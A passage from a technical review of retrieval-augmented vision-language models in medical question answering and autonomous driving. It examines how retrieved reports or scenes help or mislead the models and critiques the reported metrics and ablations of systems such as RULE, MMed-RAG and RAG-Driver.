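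Fewer than 1% of the attention heads met both conditions, all in the middle to deep layers. With these heads switched off, the smaller Hulu-Med followed a false sentence placed before the question 14.4% of the time, down from 44.6%, and it still answered correctly almost all the ordinary questions it had gotten right before. Switching off the same number of random heads only lowered the rate to 40.8%. Even with the selected heads off, the model followed a false sentence placed just before the answer 70.3% of the time, so these heads are not the only way text overrides the image.

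Zhu and colleagues also tracked the model's preference between the two answers across its layers. When the model's final answer followed the false sentence, the correct, image-based answer was ahead at first, and the false one overtook it between layers 18 and 25.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) found a similar pattern in five general models when an image contradicted what the models had learned in training. Removing a small set of attention heads reversed 68% to 96% of the answers based on prior knowledge, but at most 7.5% of those based on the image. In a check that varied the image instead, removing the heads reversed 40.6% of one model's image-based answers, so the effect is not always limited to answers based on prior knowledge. This study tested conflicts between the image and learned knowledge rather than text in the prompt, but in both studies a few heads caused much of the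 overriding.

Some of these findings have already led to fixes that require no retraining. Jung and Wang first run the model without the retrieved text, record how much attention the image receives and how sharp that attention is, and then restore both when the text is present. They also reduce the weight of text at either end of the prompt if it receives too much. On the chest X-rays, this raised the score from 66.33 to 68.31 and cut the share of spoiled answers from 13.56% to 8.40%. It also reduced the share of corrected answers from 28.00% to 24.25%, as expected if the model now relies less on all retrieved text, helpful or misleading. The method from *When RAG Hurts* did almost as well in the same test, with a score of 68.03. Instructing the model to put visual evidence first lowered the score to 65.38, and a similar instruction had also failed to help in Restrepo and colleagues' experiment.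 The medical question-answering systems RULE and MMed-RAG instead use further training to reduce over-reliance on retrieved text.

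## How medical question-answering systems limit reliance on retrieved text

RULE and MMed-RAG, two systems from largely the same team, try to stop a model from changing a correct answer, based on the image, after it reads a retrieved report. *RULE* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happens with LLaVA-Med-1.5, a medical vision-language model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 turned existing reports into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an X-ray shows a lung nodule. The images came from MIMIC-CXR, the Indiana University chest X-rays (IU-Xray) and Harvard-FairVLMed, a collection of photographs of the back of the eye. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

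| | IU-Xray | Eye photographs | MIMIC-CXR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No retrieval | 75.47 | 63.03 | 75.79 |
| No retrieval, beam search | 76.91 | 80.93 | 81.56 |
| Plain retrieval | 77.15 | 66.21 | 67.35 |
| Retrieval, calibrated number of reports | 78.62 | 80.61 | 76.54 |
| Plain retrieval, preference fine-tuning | 84.07 | 84.81 | 80.14 |
| Both remedies (RULE) | 87.84 | 87.12 | 83.92 |

Plain retrieval raised scores slightly on two collections but lowered them by more than eight points on MIMIC-CXR, where the team suspects that very long reports confuse the model. Over-reliance on retrieved text, where the model answers a question correctly without retrieval but wrongly with it, accounted for 47.42% of the errors on IU-Xray, 47.44% on the eye photographs and 58.69% on MIMIC-CXR.

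### Choosing the number of reports by a statistical test

RULE's first remedy adjusts $k$, the number of retrieved reports. Too few may miss the relevant finding, and too many bring in findings from patients who have little in common with the current one. Xia and colleagues choose $k$ with a procedure called Learn then Test, which other researchers had developed for prediction models in general:

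1. Pick several candidate values of $k$, a limit $\alpha$ on the error rate, and a tolerance $\delta$ for the chance that the procedure goes wrong.
2. For each $k$, let the model answer $n$ calibration questions and record the share of wrong answers, $FR(k)$.
3. Compute a p-value, which bounds the probability that a model with a true error rate of $\alpha$ or more would do this well by luck.
4. Accept every $k$ whose p-value is at most $\delta$ divided by the number of candidates.

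The p-value is the smaller of two bounds:

$$p_k = \min\Big( e^{-n\,h(\min(FR(k),\,\alpha),\;\alpha)},\;\; e \cdot P\big(\text{Bin}(n,\alpha) \le \lceil n\,FR(k) \rceil\big) \Big),$$

$$h(a,b) = a \log\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\log\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

Here $\text{Bin}(n,\alpha)$ is the number of errors that a model with an error rate of exactly $\alpha$ would make on $n$ questions.

For example, with 500 calibration questions, a risk limit of 0.20, a tolerance of 0.05 and five candidate values of $k$, each p-value must be 0.01 or less. If the model makes 70 errors (14%) with one value of $k$, the first bound is 0.0022 and the second is 0.0008, so this $k$ passes. A model with a true error rate of 20% would make 70 errors or fewer only about three times in 10,000. If the model makes 85 errors (17%) with another value, its error rate is still below the limit, but a model with a true error rate of 20%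 would do at least as well about one time in twenty. The p-value is 0.14, so this $k$ fails. A value of $k$ can pass with at most 76 errors (15.2%).

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every accepted $k$ has a true error rate of at most $\alpha$. Because this guarantee covers all the accepted values at once, the team can choose any of them, and they used the $k$ with the lowest risk on each collection's validation set. The method gives no guarantee if no value passes.

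The guarantee covers the average error on questions like those in the calibration set, not the answer about any single patient. The 70 errors in the example could consist of 45 among 450 questions on common findings (10%) and 25 among 50 questions on fractures (50%), and the test would still pass. The guarantee also doesn't distinguish a missed disease from an invented one, and it doesn't carry over to a hospital with different patients or scanners. A value of $k$ can pass and still do worse than no retrieval, unless $k=0$ is among the candidates.

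The proof assumes that the questions are independent, but GPT-4 wrote several about each image. The MIMIC-CXR test set has 3,470 questions on 700 images, so if the model misreads one image, it may get several questions wrong. If the calibration questions cluster in the same way, 500 of them provide less evidence than the formula implies.

Calibrating $k$ reversed most of the harm from plain retrieval without retraining, but the model scored only 0.75 points higher on MIMIC-CXR than it did without retrieval. Beam search, which uses neither retrieval nor training, scored higher than calibrated retrieval on MIMIC-CXR and marginally higher on the eye photographs.

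### Training on answers that retrieval spoiled

RULE's second remedy is preference fine-tuning. The team ran LLaVA-Med on a separate set of questions, once without retrieved reports and once with them, and kept only the questions that it answered correctly without reports and incorrectly with them. This left 1,579 of 6,761 questions for IU-Xray, 2,259 of 6,271 for the eye photographs and 1,106 of 4,951 for MIMIC-CXR. Each one yields a pair, with the true answer $y_w$ as the preferred response and the spoiled answer $y_l$ as the rejected one. Training then minimises

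$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)} \right),$$

where $x$ is the input, $\pi_0$ the model before training, $\pi_\theta$ the model in training, $\sigma$ the logistic function, and $\beta$ a constant that sets how much a given change in the probabilities counts. Suppose that, with a misleading report in the prompt, the model gives the correct answer "no" a probability of 0.3 and "yes" 0.7. If training changes these to 0.6 and 0.4, the two ratios are 2 and 0.57, and with $\beta = 1$ the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.25.

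Accuracy with plain retrieval rose by 7 to 19 points after this training. On average, the error rate fell by 42.9% and the share of errors due to over-reliance by 47.3%, both in relative terms. In one randomly chosen case, the trained model's attention shifted from the retrieved text toward the question.

RULE's training doesn't seem to have taught the model to ignore reports entirely, even though every training pair comes from a case where the report misled it. Changing the number of reports still moved the trained model's accuracy by 2 to 4 points.

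Accuracy on the eye photographs depended on the kind of training example. It was 84.81% after training on questions, 67.49% after training on image descriptions and 67.96% after training on a mixture. Xia and colleagues conclude that questions teach the model to balance its own knowledge against the reports, while descriptions only teach it to rely on them less. However, practice on the same kind of question as in the test would also produce this pattern.

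### MMed-RAG

The successor system, *MMed-RAG* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), extends both remedies. It again starts from LLaVA-Med-1.5 but adds pathology images, so it first has to identify the type of each image. A version of BiomedCLIP sorts images into radiology, ophthalmology and pathology with 99.83% accuracy and passes each one to a retriever trained on that type.

Even without fine-tuning, LLaVA-Med's accuracy depended heavily on the choice of retriever. On IU-Xray, it rose from 75.47% to 84.82% with the team's radiology retriever and to 79.09% with a fine-tuned BiomedCLIP. It fell to 75.13% with MedCLIP and to 72.13% with a retriever for all image types that combines several specialised networks. Only the retrieved text differs between these runs, so they provide the clearest evidence for retrieval in either paper.

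MMed-RAG then chooses how many retrieved reports to keep for each image, whereas RULE uses one $k$ for a whole dataset. MMed-RAG computes $u_i = \log(S_i / S_{i+1})$, where $S_i$ is the similarity of the $i$-th report, and cuts the list after the first report for which $u_i$ exceeds a threshold. With similarities of 0.82, 0.80, 0.78, 0.55 and 0.54, the first two values of $u_i$ are about 0.025 and the third is 0.35, so a threshold of 0.1 would keep three reports.

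The preference fine-tuning uses the three kinds of pairs that HeteroRAG later adopted. The first rewards the model for using the image, the second for using the reports, and the third, as in RULE, for resisting misleading reports. The unrelated images in the first kind have heavy noise added.

The next table shows the scores as the components are added one at a time. Each question score is the average of accuracy, F1 and AUROC. Each report score is the average of BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which measures word overlap like the other two but also credits synonyms.

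| | IU-Xray, questions | IU-Xray, reports | Eye, questions | Eye, reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-Med-1.5 | 68.99 | 10.04 | 66.63 | 13.41 |
| With a retriever per image type | 77.12 | 13.23 | 72.69 | 15.89 |
| With the similarity cut-off too | 79.56 | 17.92 | 75.74 | 17.22 |
| With preference fine-tuning too | 85.80 | 29.80 | 87.18 | 20.42 |

MMed-RAG's cut-off, which removes reports after a drop in similarity, added 2 to 3 points on questions. Idoko and colleagues found that similarity did not predict which cases retrieval would harm, but both findings can be true because the two papers used similarity differently. Idoko and colleagues compared the top score across patients, using an off-the-shelf encoder, while MMed-RAG looks for a drop within one patient's list, using a retriever trained on similar data. A drop shows only that the later reports fit less well than the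 earlier ones. If all the retrieved reports look equally similar and all describe a disease the patient lacks, the system keeps them all. The gain may also come from shorter prompts rather than better reports. The paper does not compare its cut-off with cutting the lists to the same lengths at random, which would separate the two explanations.

Used alone, the three kinds of preference pair gave almost the same scores, between 80.19 and 81.30 on IU-Xray questions and between 79.35 and 80.07 on eye questions. This is surprising, because one kind rewards following the reports and another rewards resisting them. Part of the gain probably comes from something they share, such as practice on questions with known answers. Combining all three kinds raised the scores to 85.58 and 87.02. The paper describes the image pairs and the resistance pairs as the most effective combination of two, but the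 two kinds that concern the reports scored higher together on IU-Xray (83.61 against 82.96).

### What the swapped-image and over-reliance figures measure

Xia and colleagues tested whether the model used the image by replacing eye photographs with unrelated, noisy ones. They took the cases that the model then answered wrongly and added reports retrieved for the original photograph. In 55.08% of these cases, the model then gave the right answer for the original photograph, which it no longer had. After MMed-RAG's training, the figure fell to 28.19%.

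The reduction is large, but the test has weaknesses. All the cases began with a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question, so any change of answer counts as copying, whatever caused it. The paper does not include a comparison using reports on random patients, which would show how often the answer changes anyway. The training also used the same kind of noisy image as the test, so the model may have learned to handle noise rather than to check an ordinary photograph against the text. When the image held almost no information, using the text was not clearly a mistake. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points out that such tests, including the one by Zafar and colleagues, do not isolate reliance on the lesion because they replace the whole image. A closer control compares an edit to the lesion with an edit of the same shape elsewhere in the same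 image.

In MMed-RAG, the over-reliance rate fell from 43.31% to 8.38%. The main text defines this rate as the share of originally correct answers that retrieval turned wrong, but the appendix defines it as the share of all wrong answers that had been correct before retrieval. If a model answers 630 of 1,000 questions correctly alone and 660 with retrieval, a rate of 43.31% means 273 spoiled answers by the first definition and 147 by the second. The paper more likely used the second, since RULE defines the rate the same way and reports a similar 47.44% on the same collection. By either definition, the rate fell by about four fifths.

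GPT-4o, with no MMed-RAG training, had rates of 12.54% for copying and 24.80% for over-reliance on the same two measurements. Two other medical models, Med-Flamingo and miniGPT-Med, copied in 60.17% and 56.75% of cases. A stronger general model may therefore need less of this training, though GPT-4o is now an old model.

### What the headline gains average

RULE's abstract reports an average improvement of 47.4% in factual accuracy, and MMed-RAG's reports 43.8%. MMed-RAG's figure is the mean of two relative improvements, 18.5% on medical questions and 69.1% on report writing. Its average accuracy on questions, over five datasets, rose by about 12 percentage points. RULE's 47.4% is not a percentage-point gain on medical questions either.

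RULE's 47.4% figure also covers both tasks. On yes-or-no questions alone, its accuracy rose by about 15 percentage points, a relative gain of 22%. Elsewhere, the paper reports 47.4% as RULE's advantage over another medical model, MedVInT, so it isn't clear which comparison the figure comes from.

The report-writing half of both averages consists of BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR, which measure word overlap and are poor measures of factual accuracy. Retrieved reports from the same hospital supply the stock phrases that raise these scores. On IU-Xray, MMed-RAG more than tripled BLEU, from 9.64 to 31.38. On MIMIC-CXR, BLEU nearly doubled while ROUGE-L fell from 13.05 to 12.34. Neither paper reports CheXbert F1 or RadGraph F1.

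Even the accuracy figures need some care. The precision and recall reported in RULE's paper for several competing methods imply that about 86% of the eye questions have the answer "yes". A model that always answered "yes" would score almost as high as RULE (87.12%) and MMed-RAG (87.94%). RULE's recall on these questions rose from 61.46% to 96.69%, so the trained model answered "yes" far more often. It also learned more than to favor "yes", because AUROC, which is 0.5 for a constant answer, rose from 0.631 to 0.771 with RULE and to 0.808 with MMed-RAG. On IU-Xray, the same calculation gives about 73% for always answering "no", and both systems scored far higher.

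### Whether retrieval or training produced the gains

Neither paper reports how well the fine-tuned model performs without retrieved text. That test would help show how much of any gain comes from using reports, because fine-tuning also teaches the style of the questions and the usual answers. HeteroRAG includes this test, and its fine-tuned model fell to the original model's level without retrieval.

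Kirscher, Koser and Pirk (2026), in *Option-Aware Retrieval and Task-Specific VLM Adaptation for Medical VQA*, found that the number of retrieved examples given to their model at test time barely affected its accuracy. For the MedReason 2026 medical question-answering contest, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on multiple-choice questions with one retrieved example in each prompt. When they then varied only the number of examples, the model answered 187 of 200 questions correctly with none, 187 with one and 188 with three. Before fine-tuning, it had answered 50 correctly, while guessing would average 40.

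The retrieved material did contain useful information. A program that compared the text of each answer option with the correct answers to similar past questions answered 115 of the 200 questions correctly without using the image. Fine-tuning had apparently already taught the model whatever the examples could add. Kirscher and colleagues' search matched only words, so a retriever that compares images might have contributed more. They also used the 200 questions to choose between versions of the system, which biases the absolute scores upward.

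The contest results show that a high multiple-choice score may not mean a system reads images well. The system reached 93.20% on the organisers' multiple-choice questions, against 29.43% for an untuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B. But on open questions, the organisers rated the visual accuracy of its answers at 1.995 out of 4, below the untuned model's 2.696. Of 16 ranked teams, 15 beat the untuned model on multiple choice, but only one beat it on visual accuracy. On the team's own set of 20 open questions, word overlap with the correct answer fell as the number of retrieved examples rose, from 0.212 with none to 0.151 with three, but the sample is too small to rule out chance.

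These two experiments had different results because their training differed. HeteroRAG used preference pairs chosen for the effect of the retrieved text, while Kirscher and colleagues trained directly on correct answers. RULE and MMed-RAG also use preference pairs, but on yes-or-no questions the preferred answer is the correct one. Their fine-tuning could therefore have worked in either way, and the missing run is needed to determine which.

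### Causal retrieval

Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Making Medical Vision-Language Models Think Causally*, keep MMed-RAG's general design but change how the system ranks reports. Their method, MCRAG, has a vision-language model read pairs of images and reports and propose links, for instance from an opacity on the film to pneumonia in the report. People then review the resulting graph and remove links that are medically implausible or that the data do not support. For a new image $I$, the system retrieves the most similar reports and scores each report $R$ by

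$$\text{Score}(R) = (1-\alpha)\log\big[p(V_F \mid V_I)\,p(V_D \mid V_F)\big] + \alpha\,\text{sim}(I,R),$$

where $V_I$ stands for features of the image, $V_F$ for the findings in the report and $V_D$ for its diagnosis. Here $\alpha$ is a weight between 0 and 1, not RULE's risk limit.

Suppose one report has a similarity of 0.85, and the graph's probabilities for its finding and diagnosis are 0.5 and 0.6, which multiply to 0.3. Another report has a higher similarity, 0.95, but a product of only 0.05. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the scores are about −0.18 and −1.02, so the less similar report ranks higher. This is close to Idoko and colleagues' recommendation to select reports by the conditions the image suggests. The probabilities in the score are ordinary conditional ones, so "causal" describes how the team built and pruned the graph more than how the system ranks reports.

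MCRAG answered 90.12% of the IU-Xray questions and 84.91% of the MIMIC-CXR questions correctly, compared with 89.54% and 83.57% for MMed-RAG. If the test set is the same, the IU-Xray gain is about 15 questions out of 2,573. Yang and colleagues took the competing scores from the MMed-RAG paper and used a different image encoder and different training settings, so gains this small may not come from the graph.

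In the ablation on MIMIC-CXR, accuracy was 81.26% without the graph and 80.34% with the graph before manual review, so the unreviewed links slightly lowered accuracy. The paper's text calls this version a partial recovery, which contradicts its table. Accuracy was highest, at 84.91%, when 70% of the causal branches were removed. The benefit therefore depends on people discarding most of what the model proposed, and someone would have to repeat this work for each new field of medicine.

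### Deciding when to search

The systems described so far search for every question. Some developers make retrieval conditional, because a search can be unnecessary and any retrieved report can introduce an error. *PixSearch* (2026), which covers everyday photographs, trains a model on examples labelled by whether the question needs outside knowledge. For example, naming a car model needs it, but identifying what a couch is made of does not.

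For medical images, the most detailed version is Med-RwR, which Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Reasoning-with-Retrieval Framework for Medical Multimodal Large Language Models*, built to search in the middle of its reasoning. The model writes a query, reads what comes back and continues. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out many answers and receives a numerical reward for each. It earns rewards for a correct answer, for the right format, and for queries that match the image and share medical terms with the correct solution. A further reward measures how much the retrieved text raised the probability of the correct answer $y$:

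$$\log \frac{p(y \mid \text{image, question, retrieved text})}{p(y \mid \text{image, question})}.$$

A rise from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a reward of 0.41, and a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 gives an equal penalty. RULE penalises retrieval only when the answer flips, whereas this reward also changes with smaller shifts in either direction.

On 824 questions about heart ultrasound, accuracy was 40.4% before training and 45.3% after training with only the accuracy and format rewards. Adding either of the other two rewards raised accuracy by less than 2 points, while adding both raised it to 51.1%. The team also trained a model to reason without searching, a control that RULE and MMed-RAG lack, and the searching version did better with both base models they tried. However, the team drew its collection of medical knowledge from analyses that GPT-4o generated from image captions in research articles. This collection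 is less authoritative than the clinical guidelines the paper compares it to.

When the model gives its chosen answer a probability below 0.8, Med-RwR runs a second search for similar images with their captions, and the model answers again. Accuracy rose by only 0.3 to 0.8 points across the benchmarks, while the model's average confidence in the uncertain cases rose by 0.12 to 0.21. If a third of the questions were uncertain, accuracy on those would have risen by about 1 to 2.4 points, compared with 12 to 21 points for confidence. Wang and colleagues present the higher confidence as a sign of reliability, but it could equally mean that the retrieved images and captions made the model surer of wrong answers.

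Kirscher and colleagues also tested a confidence rule that did not improve accuracy. The rule was meant to replace the model's answer with retrieval's answer whenever the best option's retrieval score was a large enough share of the total. With five options, an even split gives each a share of 0.2, and the actual top shares ranged only from 0.201 to 0.260. The rule changed the source of the answer in 2 of 200 cases and left the number of correct answers the same.

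Other systems repeatedly decide what to look up. In *AMANDA* (2025), an evaluator model compares the current answer with the earlier reasoning and decides whether to fetch more facts from a medical knowledge graph. *Med-VRAgent* (2025) combines retrieved medical knowledge with a tree search over several lines of reasoning. Repeated searching makes over-reliance harder to control, because a misleading result can shape the next query. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) examines, for text, whether calibrated guarantees still work when searches depend on one another. RULE's choice of $k$ does not cover this case.

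Rewarding a medical agent only for its final answer does not show which observations helped it. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment* (Cheng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a system called MedPACT. It compares the model's next step after a real observation with its next step after a matched substitute, and gives credit only for the difference that the content makes. The paper reports better accuracy on six medical benchmarks at a substantially lower running cost. The same comparison with substitute reports would show how much a retrieved report contributes beyond making the prompt longer.

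### Declining to answer

When neither the image nor the retrieved text settles a question, the safest response is to pass it to a clinician. This requires a signal that the model is likely to be wrong. *Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such signals, including the probability of the chosen answer and the agreement among repeated answers, on 12 models and 1,680 medical image questions. The best signal distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.72 for Qwen2.5-VL-72B but only 0.58 for MedGemma-4B. The signals were generally weakest where the models were least accurate.

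They also replaced the correct option with "None of the options is correct". Accuracy fell sharply, but uncertainty hardly rose, so a threshold like Med-RwR's would not trigger a second search for many of these errors. Uncertainty on the original question did help predict which answers would fail after the change, so it may be more useful for finding answers that are likely to fail than for catching errors as they occur.

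*ModaLens* (2026) tested a small classifier that detects dependence on the image by predicting whether the answer would change if the image were swapped. The study measured the error rate averaged over all possible shares of questions answered, so lower is better. On 427 questions from one benchmark, the classifier scored 0.354, ordinary confidence 0.304 and random choice 0.382. On 186 questions from another, random choice did best at 0.169, against 0.179 for the classifier and 0.228 for confidence. The ranking is uncertain because the samples were small and there were no error margins, but neither signal was dependable.

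*Twin Worlds* (2026) notes that most research on abstention leaves out retrieved text. It bases the decision to abstain on whether the model's behaviour is consistent with the evidence it received. *Dr. No* (2026) increases abstention by adjusting a model's internal features, but this worked less well on text questions that require several retrieved facts than on mathematical reasoning. The retriever can also abstain. *MedProbCLIP* (2026) describes a chest X-ray retriever that estimates its own confidence, and its errors increase only gradually as it answers a larger share of queries. These errors are failures to find the matching report, so they don't directly measure harm to the final answer.

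Learn then Test, which RULE uses to choose $k$, can also set the threshold for withholding statements. *IntroConformal* (2026) uses it to limit the share of false claims in a vision-language model's response, but counts a response with every claim removed as free of error, so a system that never answers would meet any target. *CARE* (2026), a method for summaries of medical text, avoids this by also controlling omissions. It flags sentences that may be hallucinated and separately shows the reviewer important source material that the summary may have left out. On five tasks, average violations of both limits stayed at or below the target on new data, although long documents with very short summaries still needed a lot of human review.

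## How driving systems use retrieved scenes and traffic rules

A medical system can leave a difficult case to a clinician, but driving software has to choose a speed and a direction at every moment. It can describe the scene wrongly, give a false reason for its action, or make an unsafe manoeuvre. Suppose a car stops at a red light behind a parked van, and the model writes that the car stopped because of the van. The description is correct and the manoeuvre is safe, but the reason is false. A model could also describe the red light correctly and still drive through it.

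To measure these errors, researchers compare a model's descriptions and reasons with sentences that people wrote about the same video. For manoeuvres, they measure how far they are from what a human driver did, or count collisions and failed routes in a simulator. Retrieval can improve one of these measures and worsen another.

### Past scenes as worked examples

Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RAG-Driver*, built an early system that produces a description, a reason and a control signal together:

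1. The input is eight frames of video with recent readings of the car's speed, acceleration, course (turning angle) and curvature.
2. A small network turns the video and the readings into one embedding, and a search finds the two most similar scenes among the training videos.
3. The prompt begins with those two scenes, each with its video, its readings, and a human expert's account of what the car did and why. The current scene follows.
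4. A language model with 7 billion parameters writes what the car is doing, then why, then the next speed and course.

The videos come from BDD-X, a public dataset of people driving on American roads. The model therefore describes and explains a human driver's actions, and predicts what that driver did next.

To train the retriever, the team used sets of three scenes: an anchor $a$, a scene $p$ whose human account resembles the anchor's in wording, and a scene $n$ whose account does not. The loss is

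$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(\lVert a-p \rVert - \lVert a-n \rVert + m,\; 0\big),$$

where $m$ is a fixed margin. If $p$ lies 0.9 from the anchor, $n$ lies 0.6 from it and the margin is 0.5, the loss is 0.8. It reaches zero once $p$ is closer than $n$ by at least 0.5. Two scenes in which a car stops behind a queue should then have similar embeddings even if one takes place at night. As in FactMM-RAG, the text serves only for training, and the search for a new scene needs only sensor data.

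The table compares this hybrid search with a search on video embeddings alone. CIDEr scores the output by the word sequences it shares with the human text, giving more weight to rare ones.

| | Description (CIDEr) | Reason (CIDEr) | Speed error (m/s) | Course error (degrees) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No retrieval | 222.1 | 58.9 | 0.67 | 5.61 |
| Visual search | 222.1 | 83.1 | 0.78 | 5.61 |
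| Hybrid search | 260.9 | 109.1 | 0.69 | 4.48 |

Visual search improved the reasons but made the speed predictions worse. Its description score and course error were exactly the same as without retrieval, which would be an odd coincidence for two separately trained models, so the table may contain a mistake. Hybrid search improved both the descriptions and the reasons and cut the course error by a fifth, but its speed error was still slightly higher than without retrieval. Hybrid search differs from visual search in both its added sensor readings and its training on text, and the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

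Yuan and colleagues credit the retrieved examples with helping their system, RAG-Driver, predict control signals better than the earlier DriveGPT4. Their ablation contradicts this for speed, since RAG-Driver's error without retrieval was already 0.67 m/s, compared with 1.09 m/s for DriveGPT4.

The text scores may also overstate how well the model understands the scene. The measure used to select the retriever's training pairs weights words by rarity, as CIDEr does, so the retriever learned to find scenes whose accounts would score well. In the paper's sample prompt, the retrieved account and the correct answer are identical, including the words "Because traffic has stopped in front," so a model could get full marks on that example by copying. The paper's main tables don't give the score for copying the retrieved account, a comparison that Sun and colleagues did report for X-rays.

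The team also tested the system on 58 question-answer pairs from London, without retraining it or adding British scenes to the collection. With retrieval, the description score rose from 5.7 to 48.9 and the reason score from 4.7 to 17.1. These gains are large relative to the very low starting scores, but the test was very small. A driving instructor narrated the London videos, so different phrasing probably explains part of the drop from the American scores. The London results cover only the text, not the control signals.

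A model that had not trained with retrieved examples produced random strings instead of answers when it was given them at test time. Each example takes up about 1,800 tokens of a 4,096-token limit, so the system uses no more than two.

### Matching the traffic situation

Two views of the same junction can look almost identical but require opposite actions if the traffic light has changed. Searching by appearance can therefore return the wrong guidance, much as BiomedCLIP returned abnormal reports for normal X-rays. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this in *VLADriver-RAG* by searching with a diagram of the traffic instead of the picture.

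A perception module first detects the relevant objects in the camera image. The system then builds a graph whose nodes are the car itself, nearby vehicles, lanes, signs and signals. Its edges record relations, for example that a van is directly ahead or that a signal applies to the car. An encoder turns a sequence of these graphs into an embedding, which the system uses to retrieve the ten closest of 800,000 stored scenes. The planner, a small transformer with 50 million parameters, receives these scenes along with the image, the current speed and the navigation target. It outputs points for the car's path and speed. The system can reduce unsafe manoeuvres this way, but it produces no text descriptions or reasons that could be right or wrong.

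The encoder learns similarity from a measure called Graph-DTW. DTW stands for dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses one sequence to fit another, so two cars that give way in the same manner can match even if one takes longer. If $S_k$ and $S_l$ are the embeddings of two scenes and $d_{kl}$ is their Graph-DTW distance, training reduces

$$\big(\lVert S_k - S_l \rVert - d_{kl}\big)^2$$

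over all pairs in a batch. A second loss requires a decoder to rebuild the graph from the embedding, so that the embedding keeps the relations. The encoder is needed because the exact distances are slow to compute. Chang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Driving-RAG*, who used the same approach earlier, needed more than 960 milliseconds to place a scene by direct comparison and 15 to 19 milliseconds with a trained encoder.

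Zhao and colleagues tested their system on Bench2Drive, a simulator benchmark with 220 short routes that each contain one dangerous situation. A route counts as a success if the car completes it without a collision or other critical failure. The driving score combines progress along the route with penalties for infractions. The last column converts the success rates into numbers of routes.

| | Driving score | Success rate | Routes out of 220 |
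| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No retrieval | 85.14 | 66.56% | 146.4 |
| Visual search | 86.65 | 67.21% | 147.9 |
| Graph search, trained only to rebuild graphs | 88.92 | 69.10% | 152.0 |
| Graph search, full training | 89.12 | 70.42% | 154.9 |

Visual search gained about one and a half routes over no retrieval, and the full graph search gained eight or nine. None of the percentages equals a whole number of routes out of 220. Averaging over several runs could explain this, but the paper mentions no repeated runs and gives no measure of spread.

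The strength of this evidence depends on how many routes changed in each direction, which the paper doesn't report. If graph search turned nine failed routes into successes and caused no new failures, chance would be an unlikely explanation (P = 0.004). If it turned 20 failures into successes but caused 11 new failures, the net gain would still be nine routes, but chance could easily explain it (P = 0.15).

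The gain also depended on training the perception module before the planner, as Zhao and colleagues normally do. When they trained the two together, the success rate was 66.95% with retrieval and 66.56% without it. A small part of the gain comes from the current scene's graph, which the planner receives along with the retrieved ones. Without that graph, the driving score was 88.23, still about three points higher than with no retrieval.

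When a system searches by graph, the results depend on the perception module. If the module reads a red light as green, the graph contains a green light, and the search will favour scenes in which the car rightly drove on, which would support the misreading.

### One similar scene and its correct action

*RAD* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave the model only one past scene and the action its driver took. It used nuScenes, a public set of recordings from Boston and Singapore. To find a similar scene, the system compares front camera images and bird's-eye diagrams of nearby vehicles, pedestrians and obstacles, weighting the two equally. The model chooses one of 15 actions, such as "slow down rapidly" or "change lane to the left". The table shows how often its choice matched the driver's in 4,000 test scenes.

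| | Untuned | Untuned, with retrieval | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, with retrieval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2-VL, 2 billion parameters | 0.2188 | 0.2145 | 0.1543 | 0.2610 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion | 0.1318 | 0.1240 | 0.2164 | 0.2539 |
| Qwen2-VL, 7 billion | 0.2866 | 0.3404 | 0.2908 | 0.3446 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 0.2849 | 0.3581 | 0.3482 | 0.4096 |

Retrieval helped the two larger models with or without fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, it slightly lowered the match rate of the two small models, although the smallest model's F1, averaged over the 15 actions, rose from 0.036 to 0.105. After fine-tuning, which taught the models to recognise objects and estimate their size and distance, retrieval helped all four. A model that can barely interpret the current scene probably can't determine how well a retrieved example applies to it.

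The best system made about 246 more correct choices in 4,000, but test data may have leaked into the retrieval collection. nuScenes consists of 1,000 clips of 20 seconds, so the study's 34,000 "scenes" must be single moments from these clips. Wang and colleagues put 20,000 of them in the retrieval collection and don't say whether moments from the same clip could also be in the test set. If so, the search could often find the same street half a second earlier, along with the correct action. They also don't report how often the retrieved action was the correct one.

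The match rate is a weak measure of safety. When the real driver stopped, "slow down rapidly" and "speed up rapidly" both count as wrong. The team added a score that gives half credit for similar actions, but "stop" is not in any group of similar actions, so both answers still score zero.

### Random scenes and wrong places

Few driving studies test how systems perform when the retrieved material is unsuitable. The main experiments on RAG-Driver, VLADriver-RAG and RAD include no such tests. *KEPT* (2025), a paper on predicting a car's path from camera frames, criticises most retrieval systems for driving because they offer limited safety calibration and are hard to audit in unfamiliar conditions. Two teams have tested retrieval with the wrong scenes, but neither used a vision-language model.

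Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, text descriptions of vehicles' positions and movements and asked it to plan a path. They compared retrieved scenes with scenes picked at random. Path error in the table is the planned path's average distance from the human driver's path over three seconds.

| | Intersection, path error | Intersection, collisions | Freeway, path error | Freeway, collisions |
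| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No retrieval | 2.02 m | 4.8% | 4.94 m | 4.9% |
| Random scenes | 1.80 m | 4.8% | 2.28 m | 4.0% |
| Similar scenes | 1.58 m | 2.6% | 1.83 m | 1.9% |
| Similar scenes, filtered | 1.47 m | 1.1% | 1.74 m | 1.9% |

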